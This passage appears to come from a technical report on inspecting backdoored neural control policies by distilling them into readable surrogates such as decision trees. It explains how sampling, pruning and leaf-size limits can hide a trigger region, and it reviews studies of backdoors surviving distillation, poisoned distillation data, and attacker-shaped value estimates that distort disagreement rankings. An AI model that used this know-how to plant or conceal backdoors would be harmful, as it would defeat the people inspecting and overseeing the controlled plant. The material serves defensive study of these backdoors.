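The chance that a random sample hits the trigger depends only on how many readings the trigger uses and how narrowly it confines them. A two-reading trigger is no harder to hit in a plant with 40 sensors than in one with two. A trigger that confines each of five readings to 20% of its range covers 0.032% of the space, so it is about as easy to hit as the pump's trigger.

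A grid can do much worse than random sampling with the same number of states, because it repeats the same few values of each reading while a random sample uses new ones in every state. With 100 values per reading, a grid is fine enough that the pump's trigger can't fall between its points. With 10 values per reading, as in the cart-pole test, neighboring values are about 10% of the range apart, so a band 2% wide contains one of them only about one time in five. A trigger defined by such a band on two of the four readings would therefore contain grid points only about 4% of the time, while 10,000 random states would hit it 98% of the time.

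These figures are calculations that assume a box-shaped trigger. Nobody appears to have measured how often the samples used to distill a backdoored control policy fall in its trigger region.

### Triggers the plant never reaches

If the trigger lies outside the operating states, p is 0 in normal operation. A surrogate tested only on samples from normal operation can therefore score 100% without containing the backdoor.

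Two of Qian and colleagues' results are extreme cases of a perfect match that reveals little. One of their MsPacman networks chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, and one of their RoadRunner networks did so in all 278,159. Each copy is a tree with a single leaf, so the MsPacman tree always outputs action 8. The trees match the networks on every recorded state but give no information about what the networks would do in other states, and Qian and colleagues call these results uninformative.

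Some methods avoid unvisited states on purpose. In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) build trees that show what a policy might do next from a given starting state. The trees include only states that the policy can reach from there, and the paper criticizes other local methods for using "explanatory capacity" on unnecessary states. This is sensible for an operator who wants to know what the controller will do in the next few minutes. But the excluded states may be the ones that matter to an inspector, because an attacker might be able to put the plant in a state that it would never reach on its own.

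### How a tree can lose the samples it has

The tree may not contain a rule for the trigger region even if some samples land there, because isolating the region takes several cuts and the early ones improve the fit very little.

Suppose 10,000 states lie on an even grid, with 4 of them in the pump's trigger region. Each leaf holds 0.1 times the level plus an adjustable constant, so the only error comes from those 4 states. CART would then make the following cuts.

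| Cut | States still grouped with the trigger | Squared error remaining |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10,000 | 100% |
| level above 7.0 m | 3,000 | 99.9% |
| level up to 7.2 m | 200 | 98.0% |
| pressure up to 3.2 bar | 64 | 93.8% |
| pressure from 3.0 bar | 4 | 0% |

Almost all of the benefit comes from the last cut, but CART evaluates each cut separately. If the user requires every cut to reduce the error by at least 1%, the tree stops growing before the first one. A cap on the number of leaves can have the same effect. With such a cap, the scikit-learn library starts with the cuts that reduce the error most, so it makes a cut that reduces the error by 0.1% only after every better one.

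If the tree stops after the third cut, its leaf covers 64 states, and the 4 triggered ones lower the leaf's constant by 0.04, so the surrogate runs the pump at about 0.67 where a clean controller would run it at 0.71. A reader might notice the slight dip but would have no reason to suspect that the network stops the pump completely. If the outputs are commands from a list instead, there is no dip, because the leaf returns its most common command.

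A minimum leaf size causes the same kind of merging. If every leaf must hold at least 10 examples, the 4 triggered ones share a leaf with at least 6 ordinary ones, and the leaf predicts the ordinary action by majority vote. To have a 95% chance of collecting 10 triggered examples, an inspector would need about 39,000 samples spread over the full range, or about 1.6 million independent samples from normal operation.

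Mern and colleagues set a much higher minimum, though for a different kind of tree from the ones CART grows. Each node is a command, and its branches lead to the commands that may follow. To build a tree, they simulate 1,000 or 2,000 runs from the same starting state and, at each time step, group the runs by the command that the network gives. They extend a branch only if it has at least 250 runs, which is a quarter of the total when they simulate 1,000.

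They also merge rare commands. The algorithm gives commands their own branches in order of frequency, starting with the most common. It moves the remaining runs to whichever existing branch has the command that the network rates closest to its own choice. It stops adding branches when the total loss in predicted value is small enough or the tree reaches its maximum width. A harmful command that appears in 1 run out of 1,000 would get its own branch only if the network rated the alternatives clearly lower and there was still room. Even then, the tree would end at that command and not show what followed.

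In a simulated vaccination campaign, these simplifications lowered the average score by only 1.6%, from −149.8 with the network to −152.2 with the trees. Mern and colleagues tested no backdoored policies, so what would happen to a harmful command is an inference from how the algorithm works.

### Why a reward test lets pruning remove a backdoor

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, by Ringer and Tokic, shows how much of a tree can disappear without much loss of reward. Their trees start with up to 1,024 leaves, far more than a task like cart-pole needs. The most successful of their three pruning methods works like this:

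```
repeat:
    run the tree and count the visits to each node
    remove the k least-visited nodes
    run the smaller tree and measure its reward
    if the reward is high enough: keep the smaller tree
    else: halve the batch and try each half separately
until every further removal fails
```

For a tree with 1,024 leaves, k starts at 32. A smaller tree is good enough if its reward is still above an overall minimum and has fallen since the last step by no more than a set share of the original reward. Ringer and Tokic point out that some rarely visited nodes are essential for a high reward, and this test protects them.

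The test wouldn't keep a backdoor in the tree. If the trigger never occurs while the tree is running, the nodes containing the harmful rule get no visits, so they are among the first considered for removal. Removing them changes nothing in those runs, and the smaller tree passes. If the trigger does occur, the harmful command probably lowers the reward, so removing the rule raises it and the smaller tree still passes. This follows from the algorithm's design, but Ringer and Tokic didn't try the algorithm on a backdoored policy.

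Their measurements on a lunar landing task with continuous commands show how far the process can go.

| Leaves | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |

The tree with 32 leaves had 97% fewer leaves than the full tree and kept 87% of its reward. On cart-pole, the same method reduced the tree to six leaves with no loss of performance. Ringer and Tokic report reward and size but not fidelity, so we can't tell how often the small trees still agree with the networks.

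Their other two methods don't use the reward to choose what to remove. One limits the tree's depth and replaces everything below the limit with the most common command there. The other turns a node into a leaf if nearly all its examples have the same command, as measured by the Gini index. This index is 0 when all the examples have the same command and, with two commands, 0.5 when they are evenly divided. In the two-command pump example, the index for the group above 2 m is only 0.001, so almost any practical threshold would remove the cuts that isolate the trigger.

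One simplification in the study is safe for an inspector. Ringer and Tokic merge neighboring leaves that give the same command, which makes the tree smaller without changing its command in any state.

### Better sampling and what it costs

An inspector who can run the network on artificial states isn't limited to the states that occur in normal operation. Each fidelity test then takes one call to the network, whereas a reward measurement takes a whole run. The table uses calculated figures to compare ways of choosing 10,000 states for the pump.

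| How the inspector chooses the states | Chance of missing the trigger region |
|---|---|
| Normal running, independent samples | 90% |
| Half normal running, half random over the full range | 13% |
| Random over the full range | 1.8% |
| Four in each of 2,500 equal cells | at most 1.0% |
| Random, with the pressure range widened to 50 bar | 45% |

Random sampling over the full range is the simplest improvement, but the surrogate then uses some of its rules on impossible states and may copy normal operation less accurately. The mixed sample is a compromise, but it halves the number of states that can fall in a rare trigger region.

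Stratified sampling divides the range into cells and takes the same number of states from each. With 50 divisions per reading, the pump has 2,500 cells, each the same size as the trigger region. If the region coincides with a cell, the inspector is certain to hit it. In the worst case, the region straddles four cells, and the 16 samples in those cells each have a one-in-four chance of hitting it. This is a small improvement over random sampling, and four readings would require sampling 6.25 million cells.

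Widening the sampling ranges to catch out-of-range triggers leaves fewer samples in the normal range. Sampling pressures up to 50 bar instead of 10 cuts the expected number of hits on the in-range trigger from 4 to 0.8. There is also no obvious upper limit to sample, since an attacker could choose 500 bar. It may take less work to install the range check described earlier and sample only the inputs it accepts.

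Oversampling repeats rare examples so that they count for more in training. If an inspector has 4 triggered examples and repeats each one 25 times, the tree trains on 100, enough to meet most minimum leaf sizes. But the inspector doesn't know which examples are triggered, so they have to repeat everything that looks rare, such as states with an unusual command or few neighbors. The tree then uses more of its rules for harmless rare states too. VIPER's weights have a similar effect, with the limits described earlier.

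Allowing small leaves and skipping pruning keeps rare rules in the tree, but the tree then takes much longer to read. A cart-pole tree that needs six leaves could end up with hundreds, and a harmful rule would be one of them.

The inspector can also report fidelity separately for each region instead of as a single average. If one cell of the pump's range scores 0% and the others 100%, the problem is obvious, even though the average is still 99.96%. The regions can be the leaves of the surrogate itself. Qian and colleagues print a MsPacman tree in which one leaf covers 76,141 states. The network chose action 7 in 75,899 of them, action 8 in 171 and action 6 in 71. When they asked a language model to explain the leaf, it described the leaf as a high-certainty case because the network chose the same action in 99.7% of the states.

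An inspector would be more interested in the other 242 states. A trigger that affected 4 states in 10,000 would account for only about 30 of them. These exceptions may well be harmless, and the full tree may handle them with separate rules, but listing them would give the inspector specific states to examine.

A fidelity score for a small region is reliable only if it is based on many samples. If the surrogate and the network agree in all 4 samples from a cell, they could still disagree in about half of that cell, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that they disagree in less than 1% of a cell, an inspector needs about 300 samples from it, all in agreement, or 750,000 for all 2,500 cells. Even perfect agreement on 10,000 random states shows only that the two disagree in less than 0.03% of the full range, so the surrogate could still miss a trigger region three-quarters the size of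 the pump's.

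## Does a surrogate inherit the backdoor of the network it copies?

A surrogate can inherit the backdoor, but the measured evidence comes from neural networks copied into smaller neural networks, mostly image classifiers and more recently language models. Some of those copies kept almost none of the backdoor, and others kept nearly all of it. No published experiment appears to have measured how much of a backdoor remains when a control policy is copied into a decision tree or program.

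Researchers call a neural copy a student, and students differ from readable surrogates in ways that affect whether they inherit a backdoor. A student usually learns from the teacher's scores for every possible label, while a tree usually learns only which command the teacher gave. A student can also learn from the correct labels in an image dataset, but recorded sensor readings don't come with correct commands, so a surrogate can learn only from the teacher. Most image triggers are patterns that an attacker adds and that ordinary pictures never contain, whereas a pump can reach an in-range trigger in normal service.

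### What students learn from clean data

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured attack success rate before and after distillation for classifiers of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that a classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The student networks learned from clean images only.

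| Trigger | Attack success, teacher | Attack success, student |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| Pattern blended into the whole image | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Simulated reflection | 97.7% | 0.8% |
| Slight warping of the image | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| Corner pattern common in clean images | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Broad light-and-dark pattern common in clean images | 100.0% | 96.7% |

The top four backdoors in the table disappeared because the students' training data contained no examples of the trigger. The one-line pump surrogate lacks the harmful rule for the same reason. The bottom two backdoors respond to patterns that occur in some clean photographs. About 5% contain the corner pattern and 3% contain the light-and-dark one, and each of these photographs gave the student an example of the backdoor's behavior.

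These two backdoors also survived when the distillation images looked nothing like the original ones. Students trained on computer graphics classified only about 15% of ordinary images correctly, yet the attack succeeded on 95% to 100% of images containing the trigger. A copy with poor fidelity can therefore still contain the backdoor. Attack success fell to zero when the distillation data included no images of the attacker's target class.

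A trigger this common would be hard to hide in a controller. It lowered the ImageNet teachers' accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, and a pump that stopped wrongly in 3% of its normal steps would probably fail its acceptance test. Rarer in-range triggers fall between the two groups in the table, depending on how many triggered states the data include.

### How clean examples can carry a hidden rule

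A student can also inherit a backdoor without seeing any triggered examples. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) used triggers so faint that they succeeded less than 6% of the time on clean networks. The main teacher was a ResNet-34, a common image network, and the students had three other designs. The students learned from clean images that the teacher had not trained on. Attack success in the students ranged from 61% to 99.9%, depending on the dataset, the student and the distillation method, so the students must have acquired the backdoor from the teacher.

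The probable route is the teacher's scores for the labels it doesn't choose. A classifier gives each label a score z and converts the scores into probabilities with this formula, where τ is called the temperature:

probability of label i = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Suppose the scores for three labels are 10, 4 and 2. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.2% and 0.03%, so the student learns little beyond the top label. At a temperature of 5, they are 67%, 20% and 13%, and the student also learns how the teacher ranks the other labels. Wang and Zhao's explanation is that their backdoor slightly shifts these probabilities even for clean images, and that the student picks up the shift.

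The student's training minimizes a weighted sum:

loss = (1 − α) × error against the correct labels + α × τ² × difference from the teacher's softened probabilities

A higher α makes the student rely more on the teacher. Wang and Zhao varied α and τ separately on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.

| α (with τ = 5) | Attack success, student | τ (with α = 0.5) | Attack success, student |
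|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 1 | 21.1% |
| 0.3 | 86.1% | 3 | 96.0% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 5 | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 98.7% | 7 | 97.5% |
| 0.9 | 99.5% | 9 | 97.1% |

All of these students classified between 88% and 90% of clean images correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished them.

Softening a teacher's outputs can only pass on what they already contain. Lee and colleagues used a temperature of 4 and relied heavily on the teacher, but their students lost the four standard triggers. Wang and Zhao also trained a teacher that learned its backdoor quickly instead of gradually. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on this teacher but less than 4% of the time on its student. How strongly a teacher responds to a trigger therefore doesn't predict how much of the backdoor a student will keep.

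A tree that learns only from commands probably can't inherit the backdoor this way. Recording only the chosen command is like lowering the temperature toward zero, which removes all information about the alternatives. CART also can't isolate a region without examples from it. But a surrogate learns entirely from its teacher, which corresponds to an α of 1, and nobody appears to have tested that setting with command-only examples.

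A surrogate that copies more than the network's commands could inherit the backdoor. Green and Sheppard's trees copy Q-values, and another method described earlier penalizes differences in action probabilities. But the tree would still have to turn slight shifts in these values on ordinary states into a rule for states it has never seen. An exact rewrite of the network from its weights always includes the backdoor.

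### Does a similar structure make inheritance more likely?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that a student built like its teacher should inherit more of its backdoor, in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, which introduces a defense called RobustKD. They used feature distillation, in which the student imitates the teacher's internal activations as well as its answers. Across four image datasets, students kept two types of backdoor, with success rates between 50% and 96%. A third type mostly disappeared, with rates between 6% and 24%.

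Their results for ordinary feature distillation do little to support the idea that structure matters. The teacher in the table is WRN 28-4, an image network with 28 layers. CKD and LBA are the two backdoors that survived best.

| Student | Attack success, CKD | Attack success, LBA |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, fewer layers | 96.1% | 74.6% |
| Same design, narrower layers | 94.1% | 80.1% |
| Same design, fewer and narrower layers | 90.2% | 80.5% |
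| Different design (ResNet 56) | 93.6% | 72.8% |

The differences are small and follow no consistent pattern. Elsewhere in the paper, the student with fewer and narrower layers scores 96.1% and 74.5% instead of 90.2% and 80.5%, so repeated measurements of one student vary about as much as the different students do. The BackWeak students also inherited their backdoors across different designs.

This evidence is about neural networks, and a decision tree resembles its teacher much less than these students do. A tree also has no internal activations, so it can't inherit a backdoor by being trained to match the teacher's.

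RobustKD reduces the variation in the teacher's internal activations before the student copies them, because backdoored networks tended to have more variation. Attack success fell to between 1% and 13%, and accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points on average. But the published algorithm decides when to stop by measuring attack success, which a defender can't do without knowing the trigger.

### When a copy only appears to inherit a backdoor

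A student that responds to a trigger may not have acquired the response from its teacher. Wang and Zhao tested the triggers of an earlier attack, ADBA, on CIFAR-10 networks that had no backdoor, and the triggers still worked on 85% to 97% of images. The triggers were distortions strong enough to fool almost any classifier for that dataset, so ADBA's success rates had overstated how much students inherited from their teachers.

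The distillation data can also teach a student the backdoor. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, studied language models from three families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3). A rare string of text made the teacher refuse a request, and 5% of the distillation prompts contained it. As a control, they trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher. When the string came at the end of the instruction, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples alone. Only the smallest Qwen student, with half a billion weights, needed a teacher in order to learn it.

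The students' backdoors also differed from the teachers'. The Gemma teachers refused wherever the string appeared, but their students refused only when it came at the end. When the string had appeared at random positions in the training prompts, all nine combinations of teacher and student became worse at distinguishing the exact trigger from similar strings and clean prompts. An inspector who finds a harmful rule in a surrogate therefore shouldn't assume that the network's rule covers the same region or depends on the same readings.

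Sumit and colleagues recommend testing the teacher and student on identical inputs, trying several trigger positions, and including a student trained without the teacher as a control. The pump's inspector can easily give the surrogate and the network the same readings. Training a control student is harder because the student needs correct commands from another source, such as a trusted older controller.

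### Searching for differences also copies the trigger

An inspector who worries about blind spots can look for states where the surrogate is wrong and add them to its training data. Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, built a similar procedure for image classifiers, starting from a method called data-free adversarial distillation. It needs no real images. A second network, the generator, turns random numbers into artificial images, and its training rewards images on which the teacher's and student's scores differ:

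difference = average of |teacher(G(z)) − student(G(z))|

Here z is a list of random numbers, and G(z) is the image the generator makes from it. Training alternates between the two networks.

```
repeat:
    do three times:
        generate a batch of images
        adjust the student to reduce the difference
    generate a new batch of images
    adjust the generator to increase the difference
```

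Once the student matches the teacher on one kind of image, the generator moves on to another where they still differ. In principle, this continues until the two match on every possible input. Yan and colleagues point out that these inputs include the triggered images, so the student also learns the backdoor unless something restrains it.

In the experiments, distillation without the restraint transferred some triggers much more completely than others. Across a large set of triggers, attack success in the students averaged 50% and reached 98% for the most successful trigger. So a student often learns the backdoor, but not reliably enough for an inspector to rule out a trigger because the student didn't learn it.

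Triggers are usually small changes to an image, so DHBE adds another generator, which produces small patches that change the student's answer as much as possible. The student's training penalizes these changes in its answer. On CIFAR-10, with three ways of planting the backdoor and three patch sizes, the average attack success rate fell from 87.3% in the teachers to 1.6% in the students. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1 percentage point.

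This restraint would be harder to use on a controller, because a small change in a reading can justify a large change in the command, as when a pump stops at a minimum level to avoid running dry. It also wouldn't remove an out-of-range trigger, such as a pressure of 25 bar, because it applies only to small changes.

In the pump example, an unrestrained search can lead a readable surrogate to copy the backdoor. The inspector starts with the one-line program, speed equals 0.1 times level, and looks for states where it differs from the network. If the search reaches the trigger region, the inspector adds the states it finds there to the data and refits the surrogate. The refitted surrogate is the four-line program from the start, which matches the network everywhere and stops the pump inside the trigger square.

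The sampling that removes the surrogate's blind spots has also copied the trigger. This helps an inspector read the harmful rule, but it makes the surrogate unsafe to run. It also removes the disagreement between surrogate and network that a later comparison could have revealed. The inspector should therefore record every disagreement found during training and keep the copy meant for reading separate from any copy meant to control the plant.

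VIPER and DAgger carry a milder form of this risk, because the tree may wander into the trigger region during training.

### Backdoors from the distillation data

A student network can acquire a backdoor even if its teacher has none. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025) left the teacher untouched and poisoned only the images used to train the student. The poisoned images were pictures of deer, altered so slightly that they still looked like deer, but the teacher classified them as frogs. Each also had a small white square in the corner. The student learned to associate the square with frogs, although the square alone did not make the teacher classify images as frogs.

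When the altered images replaced 10% of the deer pictures, or 1% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set, the student classified about 75% of ordinary deer pictures as frogs once the square was added. Replacing all of the deer pictures raised this to above 95%. Students trained on clean data made this mistake only 3% to 4% of the time. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 75% at every level of poisoning.

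Ma and colleagues compared this with simple poisoning, in which the square appears on ordinary deer pictures labeled "frog". Simple poisoning worked when the student learned from the supplied labels, but its success rate fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero as the student came to rely entirely on the clean teacher. The altered images still worked in over 80% of cases because the teacher itself misclassified them.

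This is a reason for someone inspecting a controller not to use recorded commands from a log that somebody else supplied. Running the network on each recorded state and using its output instead removes any false commands, but the choice of states can still be misleading. Suppose a clean pump controller had an accidental fault that stopped the pump whenever the level was between 7.0 and 7.2 m, at any pressure. If the supplied data contained those levels only at 10 bar, and no other states at 10 bar, CART could separate all the stops with one test on pressure, while separating them by level would take two. The tree would then contain the rule "stop at 10 bar", which the network doesn't follow.

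An inspector reading that tree would suspect a pressure trigger that doesn't exist and miss the real fault. If the tree replaced the network, the plant would have a dangerous rule that the original controller never had. The inspector can catch the error by running the network at 10 bar and a level of 5 m, where it doesn't stop the pump. It is safer still to generate the states independently, from a trusted simulator or at random across the sensors' range.

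### Could the surrogate run the plant instead?

If a surrogate has not inherited the backdoor and does the job well enough, the operator could replace the network with it and would not need to find the trigger. Lee and colleagues note that many researchers regard distillation on clean data as a way to remove backdoors from an image classifier, and they found that the standard triggers they tested stopped working after distillation.

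Some surrogates perform too poorly to use in certain control tasks. The results described earlier range from trees that match their teachers on cart-pole to short programs that can't keep a simulated walking robot upright. How much performance an operator can give up also depends on the system being controlled. In a building's heating system, temperatures change slowly, and a somewhat worse controller mainly wastes energy and makes the building less comfortable. If it makes a mistake, staff usually have time to notice and take over.

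An emergency controller for a power grid is a harder case. It must respond within seconds to rare faults, for instance by disconnecting some customers to prevent a wider blackout. If a fault occurs in one step in 100,000, it is as rare as the pump's trigger in normal service. A surrogate trained only on ordinary operation might leave out the backdoor, but it would also leave out the emergency response, and neither omission would show in its score in normal operation.

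To copy the emergency response, the developers would have to simulate many combinations of faults and record what the network does in each. An attacker could have chosen one of those combinations as the trigger, in which case the surrogate would inherit the backdoor. An engineer can't tell useful rare rules from harmful ones by frequency alone, and would have to judge each rare rule by what it does, or write the emergency rules by hand and use the surrogate only for normal operation.

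The operator also needs evidence that the surrogate is free of the backdoor. A neural student's attack success rate can't be measured unless the trigger is known, and even then a low rate can be misleading. In tests by Yan and colleagues, a cleaning procedure called neural attention distillation weakened a classifier's response to a trigger patch without removing it. One copy of the patch fooled the cleaned classifier in only 7% of images, but four copies fooled it in 84% and nine copies in 100%.

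With a readable surrogate, an engineer can check the commands without knowing the trigger. Suppose the safety requirement is that the pump must never stop while the level is above 2 m. The one-line program keeps the speed above 0.2 whenever the level is above 2 m, so it meets the requirement in every state. For a tree with linear formulas in its leaves, a computer can check each leaf separately. Each leaf covers a rectangular range of readings, and a linear formula is lowest at a corner of that range, so for the pump the computer has to check at most four points per leaf. This takes little time even for thousands of leaves.

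Such a check rules out only the harms that someone thought to specify. If the backdoor ran the pump at 0.3 when the right speed was 0.71, a surrogate that inherited it would still satisfy the rule against stopping. A stricter rule could require the speed to stay within 0.1 of the correct value, but the engineer would have to specify that value for every state, and an engineer who could do that wouldn't have needed a neural network. Requirements for a complicated plant are usually looser, and a backdoor whose commands stay within them would pass the check.

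## How are disagreements between surrogate and network found and judged?

A trigger region appears in the surrogate's rules if the surrogate copied it, and otherwise only as a disagreement with the network. Inspectors don't know in advance which happened, so they have to read the rules and also compare the surrogate's commands with the network's.

Partial copying makes both signs harder to interpret. The table shows four surrogates of the backdoored pump controller, which stops the pump when one reading is between 7.0 and 7.2 m and the other is between 3.0 and 3.2 bar. In the two trees, a size limit has left the 4 triggered states of a 10,000-state grid in the same leaf as some ordinary states.

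| Surrogate | Command at 7.1 m and 3.1 bar | Gap in the trigger region | Gap in the ordinary states next to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-line program | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-line program | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Tree, 4 triggered states merged with 60 others | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Tree, 4 triggered states merged with 2 others | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

In the last tree, the largest gaps are in the two ordinary states, where the network is right. An inspector who examined only the largest gap would correctly conclude that the tree is wrong there and might never test the neighboring trigger region. It is therefore worth running the network on states all around each disagreement.

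### Comparing the two as the plant runs

Two policies are easiest to compare on the states that one of them visits in simulation. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) introduced DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that compares any two policies this way. One policy, the leader, controls the plant. The other, the disagreer, only supplies a command for each state the leader reaches, until the two commands differ.

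```
for each simulated run:
    at each state, compare the leader's and disagreer's commands
    if they differ:
        save the state
        let the disagreer control the plant for a few steps
        record the states it reaches
        go back to the saved state and follow the leader again
rank the disagreements by importance
show the top k, leaving out near-duplicates
```

The output is a set of short video clips. For the arcade game Frogger, Amitai and Amir showed the top five disagreements, each as ten consecutive states with the disagreement in the middle. They made two sets of clips for each pair of agents, swapping the agents' roles in the second.

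An inspector should also switch which policy controls the pump. With the one-line surrogate in control, the level may pass through the trigger region just once. The network stops the pump there, which keeps the level near 7.2 m, so a run under its control produces the same disagreement repeatedly.

Amitai and Amir tested the clips on 74 people, who had to pick the better of two Frogger agents. Each pair came from a set of three agents with average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Some participants saw DISAGREEMENTS clips, and the others saw clips from HIGHLIGHTS, an older method that summarizes each agent separately. The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better on all three pairs, though its members were no more confident in their answers. In the HIGHLIGHTS group, some people thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth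 between logs.

In a second study, 45 people watched simulated cars on a highway and judged which of two agents gave more weight to factors such as speed or distance from other cars. DISAGREEMENTS was significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS on one comparison, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. These results suggest that people understand differences more easily when they see both policies act from the same state. They don't show that people would recognize sabotage, because none of the agents had a backdoor.

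In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) collected disagreements in the same way but compared their outcomes. Their agents had to merge into a lane next to another car. From each disagreement, they ran both policies for up to 10 steps and recorded the two end states. They then used a statistical test to find which readings differed between the two sets. For instance, a cautious policy ended at lower speeds than an aggressive one.

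To find differences in preference rather than skill, they kept a disagreement only if both policies were confident in their choices, gave the starting state a similar value, and gave their own end states similar values. Over 1,000 simulated runs, two policies trained with the same rewards for the same time disagreed between about 1,800 and 2,900 times, depending on the reward settings. The filter removed all of these disagreements. When they compared the most aggressive policy with the cautious one, 927 of 2,756 disagreements passed the filter.

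If two near-identical networks disagree thousands of times, a network and a small tree will probably disagree at least as often, so an inspector will need some way to sort the disagreements. Both methods also cover only states that a policy visits, so a trigger that never occurs in the simulated runs produces no disagreement.

### Why the network's own values can't rank disagreements

DISAGREEMENTS ranks its findings with the policies' Q-values, which estimate the future reward from each command. It first scales each agent's Q-values to a common range. An agent's confidence in a command is that command's Q-value divided by the sum of the Q-values for all commands in that state. One measure of importance is then

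importance = |C₁(a₁) − C₁(a₂)| + |C₂(a₂) − C₂(a₁)|

where a₁ and a₂ are the two agents' commands and C₁ and C₂ are their confidences. The result is large when each agent rates the other's command much lower than its own. But two agents can disagree strongly and still reach the same state a few steps later, so Amitai and Amir added a measure based on the end states:

importance = |V(end state 1) − V(end state 2)|

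Here V is the sum of the two agents' values for a state. A surrogate that is an ordinary decision tree has no Q-values, so if one agent is such a surrogate, only the network's half of each formula can be computed.

A backdoored network's confidence is an unreliable basis for ranking disagreements because the attacker may have influenced it. Suppose the pump has only two commands, run and stop, and the poisoned training produced Q-values of 10 for stopping and 9.9 for running in triggered states. The network's confidence in the two commands then differs by only 0.005. In a harmless disagreement with Q-values of 10 and 8, the difference is 0.11, so it ranks far above the trigger. With other rewards, the attacker could have reversed the ranking. In both cases, the ranking reflects the poisoned rewards, not the harm to the plant.

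The end-state measure has the same weakness, because the network may assign a high value to an overflowing tank. The distance that Mern and colleagues suggest for their trees has it too. That distance is the network's estimate of the reward lost by following the surrogate's command instead of the network's, so in a triggered state it would count the surrogate's correct command as the error. Amitai and Amir acknowledge that such value estimates may be flawed even in agents that nobody has tampered with.

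It is safer to run both policies from the same state in a trusted simulator and measure what happens. Dahlin and colleagues did this because their trees couldn't estimate values themselves. They started each tree and the original network from the same randomly chosen states and compared the rewards each collected. They then averaged the differences over all the starting states, which would hide a rare trigger just as an average fidelity score does. An inspector should look at the difference for each state separately.

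DELTA, a testing tool introduced by He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, also uses rewards from actual runs. It first tests an agent for crashes and saves the recordings, then uses them to train a second agent, the challenger. Both agents start from the same state, and DELTA reports a fault if

reward of challenger > reward of tested agent + δ

With δ set to 0, DELTA found an average of 2,518 faults in each of five simulated tasks. These were missed opportunities to earn more reward, not backdoors, so an inspector would need a higher δ to focus on serious harm. He et al. also judge each agent by the reward function it was trained on. An inspector should write a separate reward function, because an attacker may have altered the original.

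### Searching states that the plant doesn't visit

An inspector can also search artificial states for those where the network and the surrogate differ most. *TensorFuzz* (2018) used a guided search to compare an image classifier with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two agreed on every image in the test set, but the search made small changes to the images and found disagreements for 70% of the examples tried. Random changes found none in the same number of attempts.

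If both models are smooth, the search can follow a gradient, which shows how to change the inputs to increase the difference between the models' outputs fastest. *DeepXplore* (2017) starts from ordinary images and follows such gradients until two or more networks give different answers. It can also limit the changes, and someone inspecting a controller could use such limits to keep each reading within its sensor's range.

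A decision tree has no useful gradient, because its command is constant within each leaf and jumps at the thresholds. The gradient is zero inside a leaf and undefined at a threshold. The search can still follow the network's gradient and treat the tree's command as fixed, but it then has no information about a nearby threshold until it crosses it. A tree with linear formulas in its leaves has a useful gradient within each leaf but the same problem at the thresholds.

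A mutation-based search avoids this problem because it needs only the two models' outputs. It changes an input at random, keeps the change if the result looks promising, and repeats. DFLARE, the tool in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021), was built for compressed networks whose gradients may be unavailable. It favors inputs that increase the difference between the two outputs or produce a combination of outputs that hasn't come up before. The generator in *DHBE*, described earlier, also searches for differences, but it is trained using the student's gradients and so wouldn't work directly on a tree.

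Artificial states may be physically impossible. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids this by evolving sequences of actions instead of states, so the simulated plant can reach every state it finds. The search mutates the sequences, splices pairs together, and favors those that lead to new states. The agent under test then takes over where a sequence ends. For the pump, a sequence of speeds might raise the tank to 7.1 m, a level it seldom reaches under normal control.

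### Why a narrow trigger gives a search little to follow

All these searches work best if the difference grows gradually as the search approaches a fault. The one-line pump surrogate matches the network exactly outside the trigger region, so the difference there is zero, and a search that starts at 5 m and 5 bar gets no indication of which way to go. In the hand-built ReLU version of the controller, the difference starts to grow only within 0.01 of the square's edge. This enlarges the target from 0.04% to 0.048% of the full range, so a gradient search is hardly more likely to find it than random sampling.

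The surrogate's ordinary approximation error makes the problem worse. If the surrogate is a tree with 20 equal steps, its difference from the network rises to 0.025 at the edge of every step. A search that follows the gradient climbs to the nearest edge and stops there, having found a harmless error. An inspector can discard these errors by setting the tolerance above 0.025, but most of the search's computation will still go to finding them.

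A backdoor learned in training may have a less sharp boundary. In Younesi and colleagues' mobile robot, the trojan had a small effect outside its intended square, probably close to the edge. A search could follow such an effect toward the square, but only after getting close enough to detect it.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five search methods with random testing for finding starting conditions that made an agent fail in three simulated tasks. Random testing was competitive with the specialized methods on mountain car, the simplest task, but guided searches had more of an advantage on harder tasks such as city driving. Between 1.1% and 7.2% of random starting conditions made the agents fail, so these faults were at least 27 times as common as the pump's trigger in an even spread of states. The results may not apply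 to much rarer faults.

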